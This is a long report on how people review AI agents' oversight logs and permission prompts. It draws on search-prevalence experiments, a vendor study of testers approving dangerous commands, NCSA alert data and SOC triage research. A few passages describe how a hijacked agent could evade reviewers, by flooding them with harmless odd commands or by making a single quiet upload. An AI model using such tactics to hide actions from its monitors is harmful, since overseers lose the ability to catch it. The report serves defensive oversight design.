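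Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1–30%) and prevalence of 40–60%, drawn from 29 publications. On average, people's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Radiologists and airport screeners shifted about as much as novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because effects were largest in the smaller studies, but there is little doubt about its direction. Some individual experiments also show a loss of d′. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports a slight loss alongside a much larger change in criterion.

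Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2–5% of displays. That range covers the queue from the fleet's detector, in which 3.8% of records are anomalies, but not the unfiltered log, in which 0.01% are. There is little evidence from below 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the game resembles an agent log in that its targets come in many kinds, each much rarer than targets as a whole.

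Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while their own participants took under three seconds per display. They cited a study of radiologists that had found no significant effect of prevalence. A later experiment suggests that prevalence does affect slow, expert readers. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The hospital's radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 scans in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The session also differed from clinical work in other ways, such as having no patient waiting for the answer. But a log reviewer who spends two minutes on each record works more like a radiologist than like Fleck and Mitroff's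 participants.

### Why the remedy depends on the cause

A shift in criterion is easier to correct than a drop in d′, because the reviewer can still tell the anomaly from the routine record and has only become too reluctant to report it. If rarity lowered d′ instead, reviewers would need better evidence, a slower pace or more rest.

The shift is a mistake when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A person who only wants to be right as often as possible should do what these participants did, because the likelihood-ratio formula also gives a stricter criterion when anomalies are rarer. If the fleet's reviewers behaved like Fleck and Mitroff's participants, they would miss about two of the seven or eight anomalies in the daily queue. If they kept the criterion that people use at 50% prevalence, they would miss fewer than one, but raise roughly one extra false alarm a day. Agent logs are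 surely harder to read than pictures of hammers among fruit, but that criterion would still be worth using if it produced many more false alarms for each extra anomaly caught.

Slowing people down does not seem to work. Fleck and Mitroff mention an experiment in which Wolfe's group penalised fast answers with "speeding tickets", and miss rates stayed relatively high. The same group had more success with short bursts in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether it was right. Participants then remained more willing to report a target when targets became rare again. The related idea of planting artificial targets throughout the work has weaker support. Sawyer and colleagues warn that it also increases false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no improvement over having two people screen each case.

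Feedback can also make this problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when experimenters told people after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Reviewers of agent logs seldom learn whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem for them. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time sometimes do the opposite and start to count harmless cases as part of a rare category. In one mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. A team that tells its reviewers only about the anomalies they missed should expect them to become too ready to report anomalies.

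If the problem is a hasty keypress, an undo button helps, but only when the decision can still be reversed. A reviewer reading yesterday's log can reopen a record, but a developer who approves a deletion and recognises the mistake half a second later may already have lost the folder.

### Filters that make threats rarer

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested for the low-prevalence effect in email. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 messages containing sensitive personal information, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. The experiment was small, with 33 students according to *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky. Each participant in the 1% condition saw three attacks, so if the groups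 were equal in size, the 1% result rests on about 33 attacks.

Sawyer and Hancock draw from this a "prevalence paradox": as automatic filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain. The paradox applies to gates that block the obviously dangerous commands and ask a person about everything else, because dangerous commands then make up a smaller share of what the person sees. A detector that removes routine records instead makes anomalies more common in what reviewers read, which should make each one easier to catch as well as quicker to find.

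An attacker could exploit the paradox with what Sawyer and colleagues call a "prevalence denial attack". The attacker floods a network with events that trigger the automatic defences but that people easily recognise as harmless, then launches the real attack among them. This would be easy with agents, since a hijacked agent can generate hundreds of odd but innocent commands in a few minutes.

### False alarms, misses and trust in an alarm

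In the experiments so far, people searched alone. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) gave some people an unreliable alarm. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge showed a failure, meaning that its value had left a safe range. In the main part of the experiment, failures occurred in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. A quarter of the students had no alarm, and the others had one that was perfect, one that gave 32 false alarms, or one that missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

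| Alarm | d′ for gauge failures | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than students with no aid, while those with the miss-prone aid did not differ reliably from the unaided group. Dixon and colleagues separate *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is trusting that all is well when it is silent. In this experiment, misses harmed only reliance, but false alarms harmed both. Students whose aid often gave false alarms steered worse than those with a perfect aid even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Other experiments have found that misses reduce compliance too, so this difference between misses and false alarms may not be general.

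Students whose aid gave false alarms still confirmed 93% of its true alarms, but took 1.69 seconds to do so, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid never gave false alarms. The first group seems to have spent the extra time checking the gauge. In log review, a team wants its reviewers to check, so false alarms that had this effect would mostly slow them down. But more than half of this aid's alarms were real, compared with only one in 26 in the fleet's queue, and the students had little opportunity to give up on the aid in 80 trials.

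The finding that false alarms do more harm than misses also depended on students being able to see the gauge. When the miss-prone alarm failed to sound, they found the failure themselves 95% of the time, because they knew they had to look. The fleet's reviewers see only their queue, so an anomaly that the detector misses will usually go unnoticed. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms make people worse at using an alarm, but it doesn't justify tolerating misses when nobody checks the rest of the log.

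### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, a much larger experiment tested people on a coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports it in support of a product decision. In auto mode, a classifier (an automatic check that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous) decides whether to allow tool calls that would otherwise prompt the user. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as asking the user.

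Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command caused no damage. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same 1,053 commands.

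The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

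With a sample of this size, chance could move the testers' 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A common proposal is to keep a person as a second check behind the classifier. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their approval would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If the testers and the classifier made their errors independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so some commands evidently looked harmless to both.

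The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers' miss rate of 86% is far above the 31% in Fleck and Mitroff's rarest condition, so rarity alone is unlikely to explain it. Fleck and Mitroff told people to look for tools and to treat them as dangerous. The testers were given a coding task, and nobody told them to look for anything. Each prompt interrupted that task, and approving it was the quickest way back to work. The study is therefore a fair test of permission prompts as developers meet them, but a poor guide to how reviewers would perform if their whole job were to find anomalies.

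### How far the tester study can be trusted

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer one result. The choice most open to bias was which commands to count as clearly dangerous, and the post does not list them or explain how they were selected. Anthropic describes the classifier as targeting actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If Anthropic used the same description to choose the test commands, they would have suited the classifier better than a sample of agents' real mistakes.

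The testers were also paid to work in a disposable environment, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read a deletion command more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The refusal rate among developers working on their own code could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused safe commands. Without those false-alarm rates, we cannot calculate d′ for either. The classifier's 89% block rate on dangerous commands does not show that it can tell them from safe ones, because a classifier that blocked 89% of all commands, dangerous or not, would have the same rate.

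Although the testers' refusal rate for safe prompts is missing, the classifier almost certainly separated these commands from safe ones better than the testers did, and was not just stricter. If the testers refused 3% of safe prompts, close to the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in practice, a classifier with the same d′ would have to block about 67% of safe commands to reach its 89% catch rate, assuming bell curves of equal width. If they refused only 0.1%, it would still have to block 22%. An agent could hardly work under either gate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Anthropic figure of 0.4% for the share of safe commands that an earlier version of the classifier blocked in real traffic.

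The decline from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence, because Anthropic does not say how the vendor decided when to insert the dangerous command or how many testers were in each group. If the vendor chose the moment at random and the testers who reached 50 prompts were like the others, seeing more prompts probably caused the decline. Otherwise, the groups may have differed from the start. Testers who read every command get through fewer prompts in an hour, so those who saw more than 50 may have included more people who clicked quickly all along. The decline agrees with Mackworth's result and with *Cyber Vigilance*, so a real effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

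Its cause is also uncertain. If refusals of safe prompts fell from 3% to 0.5% over the same period, d′ did not change and the testers only became more willing to approve prompts. In that case, fewer prompts or an occasional reminder of what danger looks like would be more promising than shorter sessions. If refusals of safe prompts stayed at 3%, the testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, and shorter sessions might help.

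Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier is a better safeguard than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. His post appeared the day after Anthropic published the results and has the same title as Anthropic's announcement. He asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim about attacks that hide instructions in what the agent reads. No independent repeat of the tester study seems to have appeared yet. A better version would place the dangerous command at random, add prompts that look alarming but are safe, and recruit developers working on their own projects.

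Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is consistent with the study, because a developer reviewing a change they know is risky has a different task from one who must notice a risky command among dozens of harmless ones.

If testers approved 86% of dangerous commands and 97% of safe ones, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about a tenth. A `user_temporary` acceptance therefore gives someone reading the log later little reason to skip the record. Under the same assumptions, a refusal multiplies the odds of danger by about four and a half.

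## What 115 million alerts from one security centre contained

In the experiments above, researchers decided in advance how often a dangerous item would appear, but in a working log nobody knows the rate until someone sorts the records. Yang and colleagues sorted part of a log of 115,617,526 security alerts that the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, collected between April 2018 and July 2022.

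The alerts concern network traffic, not AI agents, but they are the closest measured counterpart to an oversight log. Software wrote the records, nearly all of them needed no action, and a small team had to find the exceptions. Unlike a gate, which records every decision, the software created an alert only when a rule flagged something. This difference affects every percentage below, because the share of alerts that come from real attacks is a kind of precision. The base rate of attacks among all network connections must be far lower.

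### How the researchers labelled the alerts

NCSA runs thousands of servers for more than 17,000 users, and its SOC has nine members. The alerts came from Zeek, an open-source network monitor, and each contains a time, the network addresses involved, a category and some further details. The researchers had no access to alerts from other tools, such as those that run on the servers, so the SOC faced more alerts than the study counts. Parts of the network are open to scientists anywhere, so a login from abroad is less suspicious than it would be at a bank. Yang and colleagues accept that data from a single SOC is biased, and a company with a closed network would probably see different proportions.

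The researchers could not label 115 million alerts one at a time, so they used the SOC's incident reports to find the alerts that came from true attacks. The reports describe 227 successful attacks since 2002, eleven of which happened during the period the alerts covered. The researchers matched each of these eleven to alerts from the same day that involved the attacker's or the victim's address.

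The researchers identified attack attempts using the Black Hole Router, a system NCSA introduced in 2020 to automatically block addresses that set off certain high-confidence alerts. They counted an alert as an attempt if the router had handled it and they found no benign explanation. To identify benign triggers, they went through every alert category with two SOC analysts, who helped write rules. One rule classified scans from certain addresses as the centre's own security checks. The researchers left all other alerts unexplained.

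These methods make the unexplained class a mixture that includes any attempt the router did not block and any successful attack nobody discovered. The incident reports also stop in March 2022, four months before the alerts do.

The benign labels depended on what the analysts knew. The researchers found 384 internal addresses that had raised scanning alerts but did not belong to the official scanners. Some turned out to be web crawlers, or scanners that other departments had set up without properly informing the SOC. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the router. Reviewers of agent logs can expect similar surprises from scheduled jobs known only to the developer who started them.

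### What set the alerts off

The router's decisions were essential to the labelling, so the researchers classified only the 14,429,534 alerts from December 2020 to July 2022.

| Class | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unexplained | 3,422,763 | 24% |

About one alert in 13,000 (0.01%) came from a true attack. A single break-in produced 1,101 of these 1,114 alerts, and two other attacks produced the remaining 13. Without that break-in, the share would have been about one in a million. The share is therefore a poor measure of how common attacks were, because it depends mostly on how many alerts one attacker triggered.

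Scans, in which a program contacts many machines to see which respond, made up almost 97% of the attack attempts. *Security Testbed for Preempting* (2024), a later paper on NCSA's incidents, states that mass scanning overwhelms operators with alerts and makes real attacks hard to identify.

Three causes account for about 94% of the benign triggers. Outside security firms testing the centre's defences set off 2.7 million alerts, nearly all of them early in 2022, when the firms were checking for a newly discovered flaw in a program called Log4j. Another 2.6 million alerts were mostly about failures in Zeek's own logging. A further 1.4 million occurred because NCSA hosted websites for partner projects under outside names, which resembles what happens when an attacker takes over a server. A short list of facts about the organisation thus explained almost half of all alerts. If a few recurring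 tasks also cause most of the alerts about a company's agents, a list of those tasks could save its reviewers a lot of work.

Counting the logging failures as benign is questionable. They were not attacks, but a missing record can itself be an anomaly. For two of the eleven attacks, the incident reports mention Zeek alerts that the researchers could not find in NCSA's log. The researchers do not say whether a logging failure was the reason.

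NCSA averaged 134,738 alerts a day until August 2020 and 24,965 a day from December 2020. Better rules and the new router probably explain part of the drop, but a flood of scans from a new variant of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, had also raised the earlier average.

In the later period, the router handled 45% of the alerts without a person. The researchers labelled about two in five of those as benign triggers. Blocking a hired tester's address does little damage, but if two in five of the actions blocked by an agent gate were legitimate work, developers would probably look for ways around it.

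The SOC still had to deal with an average of 13,764 alerts a day. About 57% of these were benign triggers, and nearly all the others were unexplained. If each of the nine members had read 200 alerts a day, together they would have covered 13% of the total.

### The Postgres break-in, alert by alert

The break-in behind the 1,101 alerts took place in November 2021 on a server running the Postgres database program. Yang and colleagues reconstructed it from the incident report and the alert log.

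| Time | What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| About a month earlier | The attacker's address scanned the centre on five different days | 5 |
| 9 November | The attacker tried to connect to several servers and failed | None |
| 10 November, 03:42 | The attacker gained access to the database server | None |
| 03:44 | The server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds | 1 |
| 03:44 to 07:11 | The server scanned outside machines and tried passwords on them | 1,099 |
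| 03:59 | The attacker's own address had scanned at least 35 internal machines, and the router blocked it | 1 |
| 07:11 | An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off | |
| About 08:10 | Outside security services confirmed that a file the attacker had downloaded was malicious | |

The most important event, the server accepting the attacker's connection, raised no alert. A configuration mistake allowed the connection, much as an overly broad rule lets a command through a gate. Zeek detected only what the attacker did next, and Yang and colleagues note that an attacker who had stayed quiet would have been hard to find. The five early scans did raise alerts, but hundreds of thousands of other addresses were scanning the centre too.

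Nearly three and a half hours passed between the first alert from the server and the analyst's response. The study does not explain the delay. It was the middle of the night, and the SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. The log also received more than 16,000 other alerts that day. The hour and the number of alerts could both have contributed. An alarm that wakes someone up would address the first, and a shorter queue would address the second.

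Of the 1,101 alerts, 1,069 belonged to one category, and all but one concerned the same server. Grouping them by category and address would have reduced them to six lines.

The number of alerts was also a strong signal. An average machine had 0.14 alerts in a four-hour window, and this one had 1,100, about 87 standard deviations above the mean. But the most heavily targeted machine in the data would exceed a fixed limit of three standard deviations much of the time, because it had 388,502 alerts over the whole period, or more than 100 every four hours on average. Comparing each machine with its own history would avoid this problem, but more than half of the machines had too few alerts to provide much history. The median was 203 in twenty months.

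The 1,069 similar alerts were useful later because they recorded what the attacker had sent. All the login attempts used the same name and password. The researchers searched the log for that pair and found 3,377 more alerts, and the SOC then had the router block such attempts automatically. Nobody could have made that connection if the alerts had omitted what was sent, as an agent log without command text does.

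### Attacks that raised no alert

The table lists all eleven attacks from the alert period. The last three belong to the 14.4 million alerts that the researchers classified.

| Attack | Related alerts | All alerts that day | Who or what detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account, credentials leaked | None | 55,499 | A user |
| Stolen account, scanning | 22 | 163,878 | Zeek |
| Stolen account, data leaked | None | 82,959 | Another party or tool |
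| Stolen account, spam | Records missing | 97,545 | Zeek |
| Unknown software flaw, scanning | 18 | 124,154 | Zeek |
| Stolen account, outgoing connections | Records missing | Records missing | Zeek |
| Stolen account, phishing emails | None | 134,847 | A user |
| Stolen account, cryptocurrency mining | None | 31,438 | Another party or tool |
| Open port, used to attack others | 12 | 17,946 | Zeek |
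| Postgres break-in, scanning | 1,101 | 17,839 | Zeek |
| Internal account, cryptocurrency mining | 1 | 24,921 | Zeek |

Yang and colleagues count seven attacks that triggered alerts, but this includes the two whose records are missing. Four of the eleven attacks, or 36%, raised no relevant alert. With so few cases, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 69%. It could be even higher, because the table leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

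In all four misses, an attacker who had stolen a user's password logged in as that user and then did little that looked unusual on the network. The attackers copied some meeting notes, for example, or sent a few emails. The attacks that Zeek caught mostly involved scanning or other heavy traffic. Alerts based on volume would probably also miss a hijacked agent's single upload to a permitted site. Two of the missed attacks came to light because account owners noticed something wrong, so it may help to give developers an easy way to report odd behaviour by their agents.

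After the first mining case raised no alert, the SOC wrote a rule to detect mining software. In the second, somebody used an internal account to mine bitcoin, and the rule produced one alert on a day with 24,920 others. A team that sampled 1% of the log would almost certainly have missed it, and one that ranked machines by their number of alerts would have put this machine near the bottom.

The incident reports also describe real cases of the distraction Sawyer and colleagues warned about. In some attacks, mostly before 2011, intruders flooded the network with traffic to keep the SOC from noticing a break-in. In others, they scanned the network so slowly that nobody noticed for a long time.

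### Addresses lost through aggregation

Zeek shortens its alert log by merging repeated events. When one address scans 200 machines, Zeek logs a single alert that gives the scanning address but does not list the machines. In *Scanned Unique Host*, a thread on Zeek's user forum, a developer says the only way to identify them is typically to look in the connection log, a much larger file that records every connection.

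Only 52% of the 14.4 million alerts identified a victim, so Yang and colleagues had to look for the others in connection logs. For each scanning alert, they searched that day's log for connections from the same address to the same port (a number that identifies a service on a machine). This expanded the data to 49.5 million alerts and raised the number of known victim addresses from 18,115 to 69,356, so almost three-quarters of the targeted machines had been absent from the alert log.

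The repair left about a quarter of the expanded alerts without a victim address, and its search could also pick up ordinary connections that happened to use the same port. The repair was possible only for recent alerts, because NCSA keeps connection logs for two years. For most of the 101 million alerts from 2018 to 2020, the victims' addresses were permanently lost.

How much Zeek loses depends on how the writer of each detection rule chooses to identify duplicate alerts. Zeek's *Notice Framework* explains that a rule can attach an identifier to its alerts. If a second alert has the same type and identifier as the first and arrives within a set time, Zeek drops it as a duplicate. The rule for invalid security certificates builds its identifier from the server's address, the port, the reason for the failure and the certificate itself, so a new problem on the same server raises a new alert.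 The rule for password guessing uses only the guesser's address, so a guesser who attacks a second server within that time raises no new alert. But that rule's alerts can include a sample of the servers attacked, which gives an investigator somewhere to start.

Scan detectors can drop even more. *How Attackers Learn Your Network Before They Attack It* (Sharma, 2026) describes Simple Scan, a detector that NCSA wrote, according to Zeek's *Packages*. After Simple Scan reports a source, it ignores that source for an hour by default. This prevents thousands of duplicate alerts, but the remaining alert does not show how far the scan went. Yang and colleagues do not name the detector behind NCSA's scanning alerts.

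For agents, this means that a summary line for 40,000 approved commands should give at least the first and last times, the number of different targets and a sample of them. It should also link to the stored records, and Claude Code's `tool_use_id` would work for this. The grouping rule should include the destination of any data sent outside the company, so that an upload to a new site gets its own line.

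The stored records must then last until the investigations that use them are finished. At NCSA, investigations of the 28 attacks since 2016 with usable dates took 53 days on average. The longest took 253 days, well beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

### A score for rare combinations

Yang and colleagues also looked for patterns that might have helped the SOC find the true attacks sooner. Their most promising measure is a *rareness score* for each machine on each day. They ranked all alert types by how often they occurred in the data, giving rarer types higher numbers. They then added up the numbers for the types a machine had that day, counting each type once.

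Suppose there were five types, numbered from 1 for the most common to 5 for the rarest. A machine with a thousand alerts of type 1 would score 1, while a machine with one alert each of types 1, 3 and 5 would score 9. The score therefore ignores the repetition that fills most of the log and favours machines where several unusual things happened together. In an agent log, forty blocked actions from one broken script would count once, while a blocked upload, a changed permission mode and a first-time destination in the same session would each add to the score.

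The researchers could test the score only on the three attacks after December 2020, because it required the rebuilt addresses. All three machines were among the outliers. Two other measures did less well. One was based on how irregular a machine's daily alert count was, and it singled out only the Postgres server. The other was based on how unpredictable the order of a machine's alerts was, and it singled out two of the three.

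Three hits out of three are unlikely to be pure luck, but they do not show that the score would work in practice. Yang and colleagues do not report how many harmless machines scored as high, so the score's false-alarm rate is unknown. With attacks this rare, even a low rate would fill the list with harmless machines. The researchers also chose which measures to highlight after seeing the results, and ranked the alert types using data from the whole period, including months that would still have been in the future for a working system.

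The machine in the mining case had a single related alert, so its high score may owe much to the rarity of one alert type. The SOC had written the mining rule after an earlier incident, and a new rule for an unusual event will be among those that fire least often. A high score in such a case reflects the SOC's foresight as much as the method. The score also can't help with attacks that raise no alerts.

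A later test suggests that rarity may not be what makes the rareness score useful. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* that ranking alerts by rarity alone did no better than chance across eight datasets, partly because one attack can cause thousands of identical alerts. The best single measure they tried was the number of different alert types on the same machine. Most of their data came from short simulations in which attacks were far more common than at NCSA, so the result may not apply there. But the rareness score also rises with the number of different types, so the Postgres server's five types may be why the score picked it out.

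## Interviews and fieldwork on triage, alert fatigue and burnout

NCSA's records show what set off its alerts but little about how analysts choose which ones to pursue. Many SOCs divide this work into tiers. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement. Tier 1 analysts watch incoming alerts, investigate each one briefly, and either close it or pass it to tier 2. Tier 2 analysts study escalated cases in depth and can block traffic or disable an account. In large organisations, a third tier tests defences and hunts for threats. Some SOCs have no tiers and expect every analyst to handle a case from start to finish. For alerts about Codex, OpenAI's AI triage agent does roughly the work of tier 1.

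The least experienced people in a security operations centre (SOC) usually work in tier 1. For *'Give Me Structure'* (2023), Kersten, Mulders and colleagues worked with a commercial SOC in Eindhoven that hires university students as tier 1 interns for four to six months. An intern who escalates a harmless alert takes up some of a senior colleague's time, but a real alert that an intern closes normally goes no further, so nobody corrects the mistake.

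### How often tier 1 analysts are right

Kersten and colleagues tested ten of these interns on 200 alerts, 178 from a customer's network and 22 from recorded attacks that the researchers had replayed into the system. Each intern judged 80 of the alerts. Five interns worked in their own way, and five followed a four-stage procedure: check whether the alert is relevant to the customer, look for related alerts, examine the machine and its behaviour, and look for evidence that an attack succeeded. A senior analyst supplied the correct answers for 50 alerts, including all 22 from attacks. The table covers those 50 alerts, and d′ is calculated from the group totals.

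| Method | Attack alerts judged correctly | Other alerts judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own method | 29 of 44 (66%) | 53 of 56 (95%) | 2.0 |
| Four-stage procedure | 39 of 44 (89%) | 53 of 56 (95%) | 2.8 |

The procedure seems to have made the interns better at recognising attacks but also somewhat readier to escalate. Across all 200 alerts, they escalated 28 of 356 harmless ones, compared with 18 of 356 for the other group. With these larger counts, d′ is about 2.6 instead of 2.8, still a clear improvement over 2.0.

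The researchers did not assign interns at random, which weakens the comparison. The first five recruits received the procedure and extra training, and the next five formed the comparison group. Individuals also varied widely. Without the procedure, one intern recognised three of eight attack alerts and another recognised eight of nine. Attacks caused 11% of the alerts, far more than in a real log, so the miss rate would probably be higher in daily work because of the low-prevalence effect.

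A tier of people acts as a second detector behind the automatic one. Suppose the example fleet's 200 daily alerts, including seven or eight real anomalies, went to reviewers as accurate as the interns were without the procedure. They would pass on about five anomalies and ten routine records. The next tier would have only 15 records to read, a third of them real anomalies, but the reviewers would have missed two or three others. At the hit rate achieved with the procedure, they would miss only about one.

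The four stages suit agent logs well. A reviewer could assess how specific the rule is, read the other firings in the session, compare the action with the user's request, and check `tool_result` to see whether the command succeeded.

### Two studies that disagree about false positives

Alahmadi and colleagues began with a survey of 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives, and twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. In the interviews that followed, one analyst put the share of false positives at 99%, the figure in the paper's title. The researchers conclude that most of these are benign triggers, but they base this on what analysts told them, above all one experienced incident responder, and not on a count. Yang and colleagues did count alerts at NCSA and found that about half were benign triggers, which gives the claim some support.

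The interviews show why such alerts take so long to resolve. One SOC investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. In another case, an analyst grew suspicious when a customer's network traffic stopped on a Friday, then learned that people there did not work on Fridays. In a third, a customer sold a type of folding table called a "drop table", and every sale set off a database attack alert. This was a false alarm rather than a benign trigger, but the SOC felt unable to switch the rule off.

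Kokulu and colleagues interviewed ten managers and eight analysts, and 15 of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue. According to the paper's summary, none of them saw a major issue, but its table shows that one analyst and two managers did. More interviewees complained that their SOC did not know which devices were on its network. Of those who discussed this, 71% of analysts and 60% of managers called it a problem.

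The loose use of "false positive" that Alahmadi and colleagues noted probably explains part of the conflict, but it can't explain all of it. Their survey defined a false positive narrowly, as an alert with no security event behind it, and most respondents still said that their tools raised many. The definition in Kokulu's paper is broader. It covers any legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious, including benign triggers, but most participants were unconcerned. If definitions alone had produced the conflict, Kokulu's participants should have been the more concerned group. However, the people interviewed may have had their own definitions in mind.

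A simpler explanation is that the studies asked about different things. An alert can be frequent without being a major problem if the team knows how to handle it. All of Kokulu's participants adjusted their rules by hand when false positives appeared, and one manager was proud of how well this worked. Another warned that he could eliminate every false positive, but only by missing some real attacks. A SOC that tunes its rules heavily may therefore report few false positives, but the tuning takes labour and can cause it to miss real attacks.

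Only one of the eight analysts in Kokulu's sample named false positives, so the presence of managers in the sample does not explain its result. Recruitment may have mattered more, because both teams relied on personal contacts and managers often chose which analysts took part. Both samples are too small to show how common an opinion is among analysts in general. A company that wants to know whether its agents' gates fire too often should ask reviewers how many records needed no action and how long each took, rather than whether false positives are a problem.

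### Five properties of a useful alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues used the complaints in their interviews to derive five properties that would help analysts judge an alarm quickly. The right-hand column below applies them to agents.

| Property | In network security | In an agent's oversight log |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Rules are specific, and the SOC counts false alarms and benign triggers separately | A rule matches an attempt to delete a database, not every mention of `DROP TABLE` |
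| Explainable | Analysts can see why the alarm went off | The record names the exact rule that matched, where Claude Code gives only `config` |
| Analytical | Analysts can query the data to test their own ideas | Each record links to the rest of its session |
| Contextual | The alarm includes facts about the machine, the network and the business | The user's request appears beside the command |
| Transferable | The SOC can adapt the detector to its own organisation | Each team can add its scheduled jobs and usual destinations |

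The study did not test whether alarms with these properties lead to better decisions, and "analytical" in particular is too vague to check. Explanation and context are better supported than the other properties. Several analysts said they stopped respecting alarms from products that didn't show how the alarms were produced, and the Eindhoven interns did better with a procedure that made them look for context.

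In 2013, attackers stole card data from the American retailer Target even though its detection tool, bought months earlier for $1.6 million, had recognised their malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Security staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have distrusted the alarm, while Kokulu and colleagues say that the reasons for its inaction are unknown. The case is therefore weak evidence of alert fatigue, but it shows that escalating an alarm helps only if the recipient acts on it. An oversight log should record who received an escalated event and what they did with it, and someone should notice when that entry stays empty.

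### Correct decisions without correct reasons

Analysts may also reach a correct decision for a poor reason. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC six cases from its own recent alerts. The analysts had half an hour and their usual tools. For each case, they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words. Cases 3 and 6 were true alarms.

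| Case | What had happened | Correct decisions, of 12 | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The SOC's own scheduled security scan | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | A machine tried to contact an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | Routine checks by Windows for an internet connection | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | Repeated messages on an unstable WiFi connection | 9 | 3 |
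| 6 | Security software quarantined a malicious script | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the correct decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. Someone who dismissed every alarm would have scored 67%, because four of the six were false. The analysts gave a valid explanation for only 22 of their 60 correct decisions by the paper's total, although its counts by case add up to 23. The researchers scored case 4 as a false alarm but called it a true one in a footnote, because the machine should never have sent such traffic.

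The researchers accepted an explanation only if it showed an understanding of the cause or would help another analyst. They rejected answers such as "Action was prevented, it is OK" and those that only repeated what the security software had reported. Some participants may have understood a case but written too little in the five minutes available, and they could not consult colleagues as they might at work. Still, many complained that information was missing when nearly all of it was in the logs or the list of company machines. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain well.

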